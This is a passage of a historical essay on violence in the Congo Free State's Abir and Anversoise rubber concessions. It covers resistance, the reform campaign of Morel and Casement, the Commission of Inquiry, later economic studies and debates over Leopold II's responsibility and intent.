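Many people left. The governor of the French Congo claimed that Abir had driven 30,000 people into his territory before 1903. Several groups escaped south towards the Tshuapa river, but when the Nsongo Mboyo tried to leave, the company captured a thousand of them and sent them to a labour camp. Near Bolobo, Casement met refugees from the king's Crown Domain who said they loved their country but would stay where there was no rubber.

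Abir made villagers obtain a permit even to visit another village. The Free State's laws guaranteed freedom of movement, but according to Macalpine's abstract, officials argued in government circulars that all unoccupied land belonged to the state, so nobody could settle outside his own village without permission. Soldiers pursued those who had left and brought them back, sometimes after a fight. The Commission of Inquiry accepted that the state could return people to work, but it warned that repeated force always emptied the country around a post, whatever it yielded at first.

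People also fought. Villagers killed the two state employees who came to build Abir's headquarters at Basankusu before they had made much progress. Later, an agent at Mompono led an expedition against the Seketulu that killed 400 people, and another hundred died in prison. Such reprisals did not end the resistance. In 1905 people at Baringa speared several sentries and cut off the post's food. State troops toured the area and threatened people, but the post recorded no rubber for 1905–06. Even a forest with few vines would have yielded some rubber, so this looks more like refusal than exhaustion of the vines.

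About half the population around Mompono fled. The agent at Bongandanga tried to prevent a rising by collecting rubber every three weeks instead of every two. That kept the peace for a while, but rebels later burned one of his outposts. The company publicly blamed missionaries for the revolts because it did not want to admit that its rubber was running out.

Resistance extended beyond Abir's concession. Roes notes that armed opposition and army mutinies kept sizeable regions out of the state's control, and that the state had still not finished its war of conquest in 1908.

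### Complaints and the men who received them

Leopold had lost his most independent advisers early on. When he claimed the forests for the state, Camille Janssen resigned as Governor-General, the head of finance openly criticised the policy, and the Belgian prime minister, Auguste Beernaert, threatened to resign. By the end of 1892, according to a history on CongoForum, all the king's earlier collaborators on the Congo had withdrawn. The men who remained had less reason to bring him unwelcome news, though this does not show how much he knew.

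Villagers had great difficulty bringing a case. The most serious cases went to the court at Boma, and magistrates told the Commission that many witnesses from the upper river died on the journey. People fled into the forest when the court summoned them. The state's only officer in Abir's concession, the police commander at Basankusu, never reported an illegal act there to his superiors. Magistrates could not prosecute a European without the Governor-General's consent. The Commission found that the administration had very often stopped cases against white men accused of mistreating Africans, without giving a reason.

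Many people therefore took their complaints to Protestant missionaries, and Abir tried to cut the missionaries off. In June 1903 its director told the two mission stations in the concession that the company's steamers would no longer carry their letters. The missionaries had to send their post more than a hundred miles by canoe, and the crew of one canoe reported that an Abir agent had stopped them and opened the packet. The company also forbade villagers to sell the missionaries food. After Casement paid a friendly visit to a family near Bongandanga, sentries came at midnight and arrested his host.

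Letters to Brussels achieved no more. The Aborigines' Protection Society, a British humanitarian group, at first believed the king and his advisers guilty only of ignorance or apathy, its secretary H. R. Fox Bourne recalled in *Civilisation in Congoland* (1903). It spent six years writing to them and received "nothing but evasions and empty assurances". In September 1896 it turned to the British government.

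That same month Leopold created the Commission for the Protection of Natives. The Spectator reported that an account of rubber atrocities by a Mr Parminter had caused a sensation in Belgium, and that the king had signed a decree on 18 September. The commission's members were leading Catholic and Protestant missionaries, and each could report acts of oppression directly to the Governor-General. New rules also forbade agents to burn villages on any pretext or to attack Africans without higher authority. But the Governor-General's office could also block prosecutions, and nothing obliged it to act on the missionaries' reports. Eight years later, the Commission of Inquiry described punitive expeditions that still ended in massacre, fire and pillage.

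### Williams, Morel and Casement

George Washington Williams, an African American historian and former soldier, travelled up the river in 1890 and then published an open letter to Leopold accusing his government of a long list of crimes. The *New York Times* put the charges on its front page in April 1891. The next day, the king's American supporters accused Williams of adultery and of lying about his past. The Belgian parliament issued a 45-page defence of the Free State, and Williams died that August, with his reputation damaged. He wrote before Abir and Anversoise existed, so the concession companies could not have caused the abuses he described.

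E. D. Morel was a clerk at Elder Dempster, the Liverpool firm that carried the Free State's cargo, and his work often took him to Belgium. He saw from shipping records that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back with guns and ammunition but hardly any trade goods. He concluded that nobody in the Congo was buying the rubber in any ordinary sense. He left the firm and founded a newspaper, the *West African Mail*, in which he published missionaries' letters and photographs. In 1904 he helped found the Congo Reform Association.

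The House of Commons debated the Congo in May 1903, and in August the British Foreign Office wrote to the powers that had signed the Berlin treaty. The Free State replied on 17 September, denying any system of cruelty. It pointed out that the campaign against it had grown with its exports, which rose from 10 million francs in 1895 to 50 million in 1902, and took this as proof that its critics were after its trade. Some of them were merchants who wanted access to the rubber, but the violence had also grown with exports, which explains the campaign's timing at least as well.

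The reply also stated that the posts of African soldiers known as "sentries" no longer existed. Casement had left Bongandanga two weeks earlier, after watching Abir's sentries march prisoners through the post. His report, published in 1904, was harder to dismiss than Morel's articles because a British consul had seen these things and recorded them with dates and places. Leopold's defenders answered with their own witnesses. Sir Alfred Jones, who ran Elder Dempster and was the Free State's consul in Liverpool, paid for the writer May French Sheldon to tour the Congo. She travelled on steamers owned by the state and its allies and reported that she had seen worse in the streets of London.

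### The Commission of Inquiry

Britain pressed for an impartial investigation, and in July 1904 the king appointed the three jurists of the Commission of Inquiry. They could compel witnesses to testify, and they spent four and a half months in Africa, including about five weeks in Abir's concession. Leopold probably expected a friendlier report than the one they wrote. They were back in Belgium by March 1905, but the government did not publish their findings until the end of October, and then without the evidence they had collected.

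The commissioners defended forced labour in principle but wanted the state to remove the sentries, take the power of compulsion away from the companies and free the magistrates from the Governor-General's control. The government appointed another commission to study these proposals. After looking at its membership, Macalpine expected little from it.

In Abir's territory the reforms failed almost completely. Leopold sent a royal high commissioner to make sure the company carried them out, but the commissioner learned that it had no intention of doing so. He appointed two deputy prosecutors. One investigated only missionaries, and the other brought few cases against Abir's men. In August 1905 a missionary at Baringa wrote that the company's agent was calling back former sentries and, he had heard, meant to send them to the villages whose people had testified. At the commissioners' request,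 the state arrested Lieutenant Massard, an officer notorious for his cruelty near Lake Leopold II, but the court at Boma acquitted him for lack of evidence.

The king also put an American, Richard Mohun, in charge of Abir. In March 1906 Mohun admitted that the situation was out of control and suggested that the state take over. Under an agreement of 12 September, the state would run the concession and keep the profits but pay Abir 4.5 francs for every kilogram of rubber collected there until 1952. Leopold told the shareholders to expect normal exports within two years.

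The state sent 650 soldiers and 12 European officers to restore order. They returned four months later, reporting that parts of the territory were still in revolt and that hardly any rubber plants were left. The state cut each man's yearly quota from 104 kilograms to 6, and some men struggled to find even that much. Even if all 47,000 collectors on the company's books had met the new quota, the total would have been 282 tonnes a year, less than a third of Abir's output in 1903. Eventually the state let villagers cut down the remaining plants and grind the bark for rubber, and then abolished the rubber tax there.

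### Exhaustion or reform

Historians have usually credited English and Belgian reformers with ending the concession system. Echenberg's *The British Attitude Towards the Congo Question* (1964) makes a strong case that Belgium annexed the Congo mainly because of pressure from the British government and public. Harms objects that attempts at reform achieved little in Abir's concession. In his view, the system there had broken down for lack of rubber by 1906, when serious debate in Europe was only beginning.

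Harms's dating is a little too neat, because Casement's report had been out for two years by then and the House of Commons had debated the Congo the year before it came out. The dating fits the Belgian argument over annexation better. Harms is convincing on Abir, though, because the company openly ignored the reforms and its output had halved before the Commission of Inquiry reached the concession. His explanation should give more weight to the people who refused to collect rubber. The shortage of vines and the revolts reinforced each other, since scarcer vines made the quota more unbearable and the company lost rubber and sentries in each revolt.

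Harms thinks other concession companies followed a similar course, and production figures for some of them support him. The Lulonga company, just west of Abir, produced only seven tonnes in 1905. It gave up control in 1906, as did Anversoise.

Rubber output held up in the Kasai. In 1901 the state and 14 trading firms there had formed a single Kasai Company, half owned by the state. It collected 1,400 tonnes of rubber in the 1905 financial year, 28 per cent of the Free State's total, and 1,500 tonnes the year after. This puts the total for 1905 at about 5,000 tonnes, the same figure the government had given in 1903 for a typical year. The collapse in the north had therefore not yet reduced national output, and the Free State was still earning well from rubber when the pressure for annexation became serious. Leopold's promise to Abir's shareholders suggests that he did not think the boom was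 over either.

The Kasai Company had no legal right to tax anyone, but the state's tax pushed people in part of the region to collect rubber for it. They had to pay the tax in *croisettes*, small copper crosses used as money, which they could get only from the company's traders in exchange for rubber. According to the Commission, the traders deliberately paid mostly in other goods, because a man would stop work once he had enough crosses for his tax. The company demanded more rubber than the state did in its own domain and paid less for it. Some of its agents also led armed expeditions. Thesiger found that collectors were still being forced to work in 1908, the year of the annexation, and the company kept its monopoly for more than a year afterward.

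Running out of rubber cannot explain why this system ended, since the company was still exporting 593 tonnes in 1918. A Belgian decree of February 1910 opened the Kasai to free trade while Belgium was under heavy British pressure to reform. The reform campaign therefore probably did more for people in the Kasai than for those along the Maringa and Lopori rivers, whose suffering had provided most of its evidence.

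Even in the Kasai, forced rubber collection might not have lasted much longer. Lower prices in Europe reduced the company's profits in 1907 and 1908, and it lost money in 1912 and 1913 as the market collapsed. By then, Asian plantations were producing rubber that wild African rubber could not compete with for long. Without the reforms, the monopoly could have survived a few more years, and agents losing money might have pushed collectors harder before giving up.

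### Under Belgian rule

Belgium took over the Congo in November 1908, after more than two years of argument about the terms. Echenberg stresses that annexation was not itself a reform, because it left the monopolies and the labour tax in place. The other major powers accepted the transfer, but Britain withheld recognition until Belgium gave assurances that it would draft and enforce reforms. Echenberg dates the turning point to 1910 and 1911, when Belgium applied its reforms in the Congo and British consuls reported favourably. Britain recognised the annexation in 1913.

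The reforms opened districts to competing traders and reduced the companies' privileges. Abir merged with Anversoise in May 1911 to form the Compagnie du Congo Belge, which concentrated on plantations. That July the new company had to stop collecting rubber in Abir's old concession for 18 months. Where several traders competed, villagers could refuse a bad price unless the tax collector forced them to sell.

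Some reformers wanted a judicial inquiry with power to investigate the Free State's crimes and punish those responsible, but Belgium did not set one up. The companies survived under new names, and the colony kept the Force Publique. Roes notes that the colony also went on recruiting soldiers by force, and officials later made villagers grow cotton.

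## The king, the incentives or the colonial setting

Leopold lost control of the Congo in 1908, but its army, many of its officials and forced labour remained, so it is hard to tell how much of the violence came from Leopold himself and how much from the lack of anyone to stop him, the concession system or colonial conquest in general. These explanations overlap, but they imply different things about other places. If the king's character was decisive, for instance, other rulers should have collected rubber far less cruelly.

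### The same man in Belgium and the Congo

David Althaus, in an online discussion of power and exploitation, argues that individual traits mattered even in colonialism. All colonial rule was exploitative, he writes, but Leopold's was extraordinarily brutal. The comparison depends heavily on which other colony is chosen. William Bentinck, a British governor-general of India, banned the burning of widows, yet famines under British rule in India killed millions. Even if the Free State was worse than most colonies, the king's character may not be the reason, because the Free State also differed from them in its rubber, its shortage of money and its form of government.

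In *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007), the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita tried to hold the king's character constant by comparing the two countries Leopold ruled at once, Belgium and the Congo Free State. Leopold had the same upbringing, religion and temperament in both, so Bueno de Mesquita explains the difference in how he governed by how many supporters he needed in each. Every ruler needs the support of some group to stay in power, which Bueno de Mesquita calls the winning coalition. A ruler with 100 million francs to spend could give 100 supporters a million each. If he needed a million supporters, they would get only 100 francs each, and he would do better to build a railway they could all use. The fewer supporters rulers need, the more they tend to pay them off and keep the remaining money instead of providing public services.

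In Belgium, workers gained the right to strike in 1873. Leopold backed a large programme of road and railway building in 1886, partly to relieve unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that barred children under twelve from employment and limited older children to twelve hours a day. In the Congo he needed only a small group of officials, officers and investors, and he gave the inhabitants no such protection.

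The theory fits Belgium less neatly than Bueno de Mesquita suggests. Early in Leopold's reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians, about one in 44, could vote. Few of the workers who gained the right to strike can have been voters. Leopold also needed ministers and a parliament to pass laws, so the Belgian reforms partly reflect what other people wanted. Bueno de Mesquita notes that the king regretted these limits on his power. The constitution may have improved his conduct more by taking decisions away from him than by changing his incentives.

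Either way, Leopold did far less harm where others could stop him. This is good evidence that accountability mattered, but it does not make his character irrelevant. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's rule in the Congo reflected his character more closely, because there he could choose his own institutions.

Leopold also ruled different people in the two countries. He may have cared about Belgians in a way he did not care about Africans, and the comparison cannot separate that from the effect of a parliament. Bueno de Mesquita answers with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who ruled the same territory from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu also relied on a small group of supporters, stole public money on a vast scale and, by Bueno de Mesquita's account, murdered hundreds of thousands of people. A popular version of the argument, published in The Globalist, warns against blaming what happened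 in the Congo on a flaw in Leopold's character or on racism. Mobutu's record shows that a ruler could loot and kill there without being a European racist, but not that racism was unimportant under Leopold. Mobutu also took over a country that Leopold and the Belgians had already shaped.

Bueno de Mesquita adds that atrocities elsewhere in colonial Africa never reached the level of those in the Free State, because governments in Europe restrained their colonists at least a little. He gives no figures for this, and the French Congo does not fit his claim well.

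### Rubber without Leopold

France had an elected parliament, but it too handed much of its Congo territory to concession companies. Roes notes that governments short of cash did this throughout the region, including in Portuguese Mozambique. The historian Daniel Vangroenweghe found that one French concession, the Mpoko Company near Bangui, resembled Leopold's system far more closely than historians had thought (*The 'Leopold II' concession system exported to French Congo*, 2006).

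The Mpoko company in the French Congo used similar methods partly because it employed some of the same people. Belgians held about half of its shares. Its director in Africa, a Norwegian named Schiötz, came from Leopold's Crown Domain, as did his first European agents and the first thirty Africans who worked for him. Mpoko's case therefore shows that the methods could be used across the border, under a government that answered to voters, but not that the French would have arrived at them on their own. France sent the explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza to investigate its colony in 1905, but did not publish his commission's report.

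The Putumayo district of the upper Amazon, claimed by both Peru and Colombia, is a cleaner test because it had no connection with Leopold. A company run by the Peruvian trader Julio César Arana, and registered in London from 1907, forced Indigenous people to collect wild rubber. Roger Casement, who had reported on the Free State in 1903, investigated in 1910. He described armed overseers who earned a commission on the rubber and who flogged, starved and killed people to get it. Having investigated both places, Casement may have noticed the similarities more readily than the differences. Even so, the Putumayo had no king or European colonial government, yet like the Free State it had rubber scattered through a forest, agents whose pay depended on weight, and no court within reach.

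Rubber could be collected in other ways. In the Portuguese Congo, where trade was free, good prices had brought in plenty of it. Roes mentions Upper Guinea, also under French rule, as another contrast with the Free State. If both Mpoko and a more commercial rubber trade could develop under French rule, a company's operating terms probably mattered more than which country governed the territory.

### Forced cotton and Roes's seven causes

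Roes points out that Belgium later forced Congolese villagers to grow cotton without the same culture of violence. This suggests that forced labour alone does not explain the violence of the rubber trade.

Several things had changed, so it is hard to say which made the difference. The colonial state had become more centralised, controlled more of the country and answered to the Belgian parliament. Cotton growers, unlike rubber gatherers, also did not have to walk farther each year to meet the same quota. Cotton growing was still harsh, and Roes stresses that coercion and systematic violence never disappeared from Belgian rule.

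Roes proposes seven overlapping causes for the violence of the Free State.

| Cause | How it led to violence |
|---|---|
| Conquest and political culture | Officials thought the state's survival and expansion justified force, and accepted workers' deaths as a cost of progress |
| Economic exploitation | The king pressed for revenue, and bonuses rewarded agents for excess |
| Lack of money and staff | The state could not supervise collectors or its own agents |
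| African resistance | Officials answered revolt, flight and sabotage with more terror |
| Existing conflicts and slave-raiding networks | The state made allies of raiders and copied their methods |
| Perpetrators' own motives | Men with unchecked power used it for money, sex or prestige, and became used to violence |
| Racism | Europeans gave African lives little weight |

The lack of money was partly Leopold's choice. Rubber had greatly improved the state's finances by 1895, but he kept underfunding the administration to pay for his imperial projects and monuments. Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain, thought the main problem was that the state was preoccupied with revenue and had no effective civil administration. The British consul Thesiger and the Brussels professor Cattier thought so too.

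Slave traders connected with the Nile, Zanzibar and Angola had turned large parts of the Congo basin into raiding grounds before Leopold's men arrived. His officials relied on Zanzibaris and other intermediaries to tell them about the region and how to govern it, which helps explain why they adopted the raiders' practice of posting armed men in villages. They also allied with powerful slavers. Some African leaders protected their own people by passing the state's demands on to weaker neighbours. The Mbole of the Lomami region called Free State officials *Atama-Atama*, the name they had already given the slave raiders.

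People rebelled because the state had invaded or because a company was forcing them to work, so their resistance explains why the violence escalated but not why it began.

Roes is most persuasive on the perpetrators, whom he refuses to treat as "profit-maximizing stick-figures". Many were young, inexperienced and alone at their posts, and historians have suggested that loneliness, fever, drugs and alcohol affected how they behaved. They also knew that punishment was unlikely. In December 1903 Baron Nisco, acting president of the appeal court at Boma, noted that the violence Europeans routinely used on Africans had no legal basis, but that the authorities had to tolerate it because the law gave Europeans too few means of imposing their will.

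A list of causes this long can fit almost any outcome. Roes accepts that historians still have to work out how the causes combined in particular places. The comparisons help a little. Racism and violent conquest were common across colonial Africa, so neither can explain by itself why Abir's territory suffered more than a cotton district. Commissions on rubber, armed sentries and the lack of a nearby court are better candidates, since the Putumayo had much the same combination.

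### Gilley and Hochschild on colonial government

Bruce Gilley, an American political scientist, thinks the Congo suffered from too little colonialism. His essay *King Hochschild's Hoax* (The American Conservative, 2023) attacks Hochschild's book. Gilley points out that the Free State had very few administrators and soldiers for a territory a third the size of the continental United States, so it controlled very little of what happened there. He says African soldiers committed limited abuses where no European was supervising them, and conditions improved as soon as Belgium took over. He notes that even Morel, the regime's leading critic, wanted Britain or Germany to colonise the area.

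Gilley is right that supervision was poor, and Roes and several critics at the time agreed. But his argument leaves out that the companies deliberately posted armed sentries in the villages. The state could also send soldiers up the river when a village fell behind with its rubber. The state had enough power to collect the tax, but it made much less effort to protect the people who paid it. The French Congo had the kind of government that Gilley thinks the Free State lacked, and the Mpoko company still operated there.

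His figure of about 10,000 killed is also hard to accept. It is his estimate of what the confirmed cases might add up to, but nobody recorded most deaths in the country. By Harms's figures, thousands of people may have died in 1899 in the prisons at just two Abir posts.

In *The Ghost Still Haunts*, an exchange the magazine later printed, Hochschild and Gilley disagreed over whether the Free State was a colony. Hochschild replied that the British and Dutch East India companies had also issued regulations, built prisons and conscripted workers to extract wealth, and that this was colonialism too. Many of Leopold's officials kept the same or similar jobs after 1908. In Hochschild's view, conditions began to improve only around 1920, when the Belgians realised that they would otherwise run out of workers. Gilley answered that the Free State, unlike European colonies, was not accountable to a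 liberal state at home.

Apart from the dispute over the word, Gilley's answer is close to Bueno de Mesquita's position that Leopold did so much harm because nobody could hold him to account. Gilley's claim of a "miraculous improvement" in 1908 is much weaker. Belgium began to replace the labour tax with money taxes, but Roes finds little evidence that annexation was a turning point in practice, and forced rubber collection continued in the Kasai and Lomami regions after 1908.

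Hochschild conceded one of Gilley's criticisms. Hochschild's book quotes Charles Lemaire, the first commissioner of the Équateur district, as telling the government that to gather rubber "one must cut off hands, noses and ears". In the full passage, Lemaire says he refused to collect rubber and gave this as his reason. The shortened quotation made a warning look like a recommendation, so it cannot support the claim that mutilation was official policy. The full passage still counts against the government, because if Lemaire's later account is accurate, one of its own district commissioners had warned it what collecting rubber would involve, and it went ahead. Lemaire was no humanitarian at the time, since his early diaries list villages he had burned and people his men had killed.

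### The old borders of Abir and Anversoise

Lowes and Montero compare places on either side of the old borders of the Abir and Anversoise concessions. Leopold ruled both sides, but only the people inside the concessions lived under a company with a monopoly and the legal right to force them to work.

Their method tests for a sudden change at the border. Schooling might rise or fall gradually across a region for many reasons, such as distance from a large town, but a sharp drop at a line that no longer matches any political boundary is much more likely to come from the concessions. The table shows the gaps between people just inside and just outside the border, first for everyone within 100 kilometres of it and then for narrower strips of about 40 to 65 kilometres.

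| Gap for people inside the old concessions | Within 100 km | Narrower strip |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 1.4 fewer | 1.8 fewer |
| Share who can read | 15 percentage points lower | 19 points lower |
| Household wealth score | 23 per cent lower | 30 per cent lower |
| Women's height for age | 9 percentile points lower | 11 points lower |
| Children's height for age | 9 percentile points lower | 9 points lower |

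The average person in the sample had about five years of schooling, so losing 1.4 years is a large loss. Lowes and Montero describe the first wealth gap as 26 per cent, but this is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to an ordinary percentage gap of 23 per cent. The wealth score measures possessions, so the gap in income could be larger or smaller.

The concessions' borders followed river basins, and living conditions might differ between basins for reasons unrelated to rubber. The researchers therefore ran the same test on the country's other major basins and found smaller gaps in most of them. Inside the concessions, people were also worse off near posts that had collected more rubber. Migration is harder to rule out, because some of the gap could exist because the most capable people left the concessions. The researchers calculate that very many would have had to leave to explain all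 of it.

To find out why the damage had lasted, they surveyed 520 people in 2015 in Gemena, a town near the edge of Anversoise's old concession. Colonial officials founded the town in the 1920s, after the company had gone, so nearly everyone there traced their family to a village elsewhere. About half of those villages lay inside one of the concessions. Chiefs in these villages were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than chiefs in the other villages, and more likely to have inherited their position. They also took less responsibility for things like repairing roads, maintaining schools and settling disputes. The figure for elections is based on only 255 people's answers and has a margin of error that runs from roughly 9 to 60 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

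The companies' treatment of chiefs is a plausible explanation. The companies imprisoned, killed or replaced chiefs who would not cooperate. In each village a head sentry, the *kapita*, recruited eight to ten bodyguards and humiliated respected men, making heads of families carry soil and rubbish alongside slaves. Some sentries took over settling disputes and married the headmen's wives and daughters. *Kapita* is now a word for "chief" in Lingala, one of the country's main languages.

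Lowes and Montero had expected people from the concessions to be less trusting as well, but these people trusted others more, felt closer to them and more often agreed that people should share their income. The researchers suggest that villagers came to rely on one another because their chiefs had stopped protecting them. The games they ran in Gemena support this only weakly. People from the concessions gave away no more of their own money than others did. When they could take some of what another player had earned, they took about five percentage points more, which may show a belief in sharing or less respect for other people's earnings.

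The gaps in education and income had largely closed among families who had lived in Gemena for more than one generation. This suggests that the harm persists more in the villages and their institutions than in the people who come from them.

None of this measures how many people died. The surveys could reach only living people in places that still had inhabitants, so they could not interview or measure anyone from a village that sentries had wiped out or a family that had left no descendants. A company that killed relatively few people but left behind a line of bad chiefs could produce a wider gap today than one that killed many people in a place that later recovered. The study also measures only the difference between the two sides of the borders. People outside them suffered too, at the hands of the state and of firms such as La Lulanga, so Lowes and Montero regard their results as a lower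 bound on the harm from colonial extraction.

The border comparison still helps identify what caused the harm. Leopold ruled on both sides, so his character cannot explain a sudden drop at the edge of a concession, but the way he let the companies operate can. The study does not show which part of that arrangement did the most damage, because monopoly, violence and the takeover of chiefs all arrived together.

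### One optimizer or many

The picture of the Free State as a single optimizer that chose whatever methods raised the most revenue describes the top of the regime fairly well. Leopold and his Governor-General kept asking for more money, and the companies paid their agents by the weight of rubber they collected. The picture also helps explain why similar methods appeared on the Putumayo, where a different company wanted rubber from a similar forest.

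It describes the people lower down less well, because each had his own goal. An agent wanted to earn as much commission as he could before his contract ended. A sentry wanted his share from the villagers, and a soldier needed enough severed hands to account for his cartridges. Pursuing several of these goals left the treasury with less rubber. A single optimizer with Abir's thirty-year concession would presumably have protected the vines and kept the collectors alive. The state's African allies had their own wars and rivalries, and the soldiers at Leopoldville who flogged children for laughing were not advancing any measured goal.

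Roes notes that senior officials, such as district commissioners, also ordered extreme violence in at least some cases. The regime is best understood as many people with separate aims. The demand for revenue pushed most of them in the same direction, and few had to answer for what they did.

Leopold bears much of the responsibility for that arrangement. He ruled by decree, granted the concessions, and kept the administration and courts weak even after rubber gave him the money to improve them. But once the system existed, it no longer depended on his character. A parliament that forced a greedy king to abolish the commissions, the sentries and the distant courts would probably have saved more lives than a kinder king who kept them.

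## Indifference, racism and the question of intent

The people who ran the rubber system had different aims, so no single state of mind can explain all the killing. At least four can be illustrated by imagining different owners of a factory whose waste poisons a river. One owner dumps the waste because he wants the villagers downstream dead. Another poisons one village to frighten its neighbours into selling their land. A third has read a doctor's report that the waste is making people ill, but keeps dumping it because treating it would cost money. A fourth has never heard that anyone is ill.

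The owner who wants the villagers dead may hate them, or he may want them gone for some other reason. The owner who ignores the doctor's report is indifferent. So is the owner who knows nothing, if he never asked because the answer would have made no difference to him. The owner who uses terror is harder to classify, because he kills on purpose but would settle for a threat if it worked. He is indifferent too, since he gives the victims' suffering no weight, so indifference covers deliberate murder as well as neglect.

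### What Leopold knew

Around the time of annexation, the king's men burned a large part of the Free State's archives. Roes thinks they were probably hiding Leopold's financial dealings rather than the human cost. The Belgian historian Pierre-Luc Plasman, in *Le Gouvernement bicéphale de l'état indépendant du Congo et le red rubber*, used surviving letters and private papers to work out much of the information that reached the king.

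| Date | What reached Leopold | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | His administrator in the Congo, Sir Francis de Winton, confirmed that agents whipped African staff for the slightest reason | Apparently gave no direct order; a law on labour contracts followed in 1888 |
| 1896 | British and German newspapers attacked the Free State after Lothaire hanged the trader Charles Stokes | Created the Commission for the Protection of Natives, which had no real power |
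| 1897 | Further reports of abuses | Wrote to staff of every rank, and began sending personal envoys to inspect |
| About 1900 | Informants outside the administration told him of mass killings of the Budja people in Anversoise's territory | Flew into a rage, demanded severe orders and let a prosecutor pursue Lothaire |
| 1905–06 | His own Commission of Inquiry confirmed the abuses | Accepted reforms, but insisted that they must not reduce revenue |

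In a letter to his staff dated 16 June 1897, the king hoped that the example of white officers would teach African soldiers a horror of the "human trophies" he said they were ready to take pride in. He almost certainly meant severed hands, which suggests he had heard about them by then, and he was already blaming African custom for them. He also told officers that cruelty ruins authority, and that the programme for everyone was work.

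*Léopold II, roi des Belges et souverain du Congo* (2021), an article in the bulletin of the Belgian nobility's association, is more lenient. According to the article, Leopold never ordered the violence and was relatively ill informed, sometimes discovering chilling accusations in his daily copy of *The Times*. In its account, he was still responsible as sovereign, but he wanted the abuses to stop and his orders were too weak to stop them.

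There is some truth in the claim that Leopold was kept uninformed. By 1900 the king spent more time abroad, and officials mostly sent him summaries. Charles Liebrechts, who ran the Interior department in Brussels, also had reasons to keep information from him. Liebrechts's father-in-law was a founding shareholder of Anversoise, and his brother Louis had been its director in Africa. A former state prosecutor, Marcellin De Saegher, accused Louis of serious abuses and Charles of covering them up. These suspicions circulated among senior officials in 1905 and 1906, when each had an interest in blaming someone else, so they prove little by themselves.

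Leopold could follow the Congo closely when he wanted to. During Stanley's expedition he even checked the brand of tinned food for the European staff. At the turn of the century he took an interest in almost nothing except revenue and the occupation of the Bahr-el-Ghazal, a region near the upper Nile, according to *Conclusions générales*, the closing chapter of Plasman's doctoral thesis. Nobody stopped him from asking how many people had died. Barbara Emerson, one of his biographers, concluded that he was greedy for money and chose to take no interest when things got out of control.

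Leopold's anger is harder to reconcile with the thesis of indifference, because if he gave no weight to other people's deaths, he should not have minded hearing about them. He may have minded mainly because of his reputation. In September 1896 he wrote that he and his officials could not sit with folded arms, because civilisation had made outcasts of them. Plasman finds that the government acted only during a crisis or scandal. The prosecutions that the Governor-General, Théophile Wahis, began in the late 1890s seem to have been concentrated near Protestant missions, where witnesses were likely to write home. However, the king did not intend his 1897 letter for the official gazette, which suggests that he wanted to change how his agents behaved as well as what newspapers wrote about them.

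Leopold's conduct when reform began to cost money is better evidence. *L'État indépendant du Congo et Léopold II (1876-1906)* (Plasman, 2015) describes him using all his influence between 1899 and 1901 to stop the companies' abuses. The companies' profits then fell, and he did not carry the reforms through. He came to see the British campaign as mere jealousy and several times denied that there were any abuses. In 1906 the officials drafting new decrees agreed to lighten the labour tax, but Leopold insisted that income must not suffer. He cannot have been ignorant of the abuses by then, since his own Commission's report had been in print for months.

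Plasman thinks Leopold, who was old and had become rigid in his views, wanted the money to finish his building programme and leave the dynasty rich, rather than for himself. Van Eetvelde, Leopold's former chief minister for the Congo, gave much the same explanation in about 1909. Prince Albert, Leopold's nephew and successor, thought the Free State's motto was "work in Africa, gold in Brussels". Villagers on the Maringa were no better off because their rubber paid for public monuments rather than private luxuries. Leopold seems to have given the deaths some weight, but less than he gave to a fall in revenue.

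### Officials in Brussels and Boma

The officials around the king knew more of the details, and some wrote them down. In July 1891 van Eetvelde thought Charles Lemaire, the commissioner of the Équateur district, was a good officer but too intent on levying goods from the population, which might turn people against the state. Sixteen months later, after the state had run short of money and changed its policy, he advised the king to press Lemaire for recruits, rubber and other products. When George Washington Williams published his accusations, van Eetvelde recommended avoiding a public quarrel because he knew how ferocious several officers were.

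The administration at Boma was no better at acting on what it knew. Wahis forbade burning villages in reprisal as soon as he became Governor-General in 1891, but the next year a French traveller, the duc d'Uzès, wrote that officials burned them on any pretext. In 1893 the state's demand for porters set off a rebellion near the rapids of the lower Congo. Wahis admitted that some officials had been brutal, but the state needed its loads carried, so he sent the Force Publique to put the rebels down. In circulars of 1899, his government conceded that crimes came to light only by chance, that some had become habits, and that staff felt sure of going unpunished. At the end of 1902 Liebrechts himself wrote that men in the upper Ituri, in the north-east, were still behaving "like wild beasts".

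Meanwhile the officials went on paying for results, although the state had formally abolished bonuses on produce. In 1898 it sent Arthur Bolle, an experienced director from the Brussels administration, to the Lake Leopold II district, which contained most of the Crown Domain, the king's private land. Rubber deliveries there were disappointing, and Bolle agreed with van Eetvelde that he would receive 15,000 francs if the district produced more than thirty tonnes a month for two months running. This was more than eight times an Abir agent's basic annual salary.

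None of these men seems to have wanted Africans dead, but they knew in general terms what was happening and kept the arrangements that caused it. Plasman judges that the government made terror possible without authorising or wanting it. That judgement fits the circulars, but it fits Bolle's contract less well, and it does not fit the manual that gave every station instructions for taking hostages.

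### Officers, agents and sentries

The men who gave orders in the districts could see the bodies, and several of them explained why they killed.

Léon Fiévez followed Lemaire as commissioner of Équateur. Hochschild quotes his account of making war on nearby villages when they failed to supply his post with fish and manioc. Fiévez said that "one example was enough: a hundred heads cut off", and that food had arrived regularly ever since. He described his aim as ultimately humanitarian, because killing a hundred people had allowed five hundred others to live.

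In the 1950s a man named Tswambe told Belgian missionaries how people in the district had seen Fiévez, whom they called the "Devil of the Equator". Soldiers brought Fiévez baskets of hands to count. Tswambe had watched a soldier called Molili put ten arrested villagers in a net, weight it with stones and drown them in the river. He was speaking about sixty years later, so the details may have shifted, but Fiévez's boast supports the general picture. *Conclusions générales* suggests that Fiévez probably borrowed the cutting of hands from the warfare of the Bangala, a people of the upper river, and used it to keep track of ammunition. Vangroenweghe disagrees that he borrowed it from them. On either account, Fiévez used the dead to control the survivors and was pleased that it worked.

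Jules Jacques's letter threatening to exterminate the people of Inongo for cutting vines is more extreme. Before the threat, he wrote that his men would have to strike them until "absolute submission or complete extinction". Extinction made no sense as an economic plan, since dead villagers could not collect rubber, though it made good sense as a threat. Even so, Jacques named it as one of two acceptable results, not as a regrettable accident.

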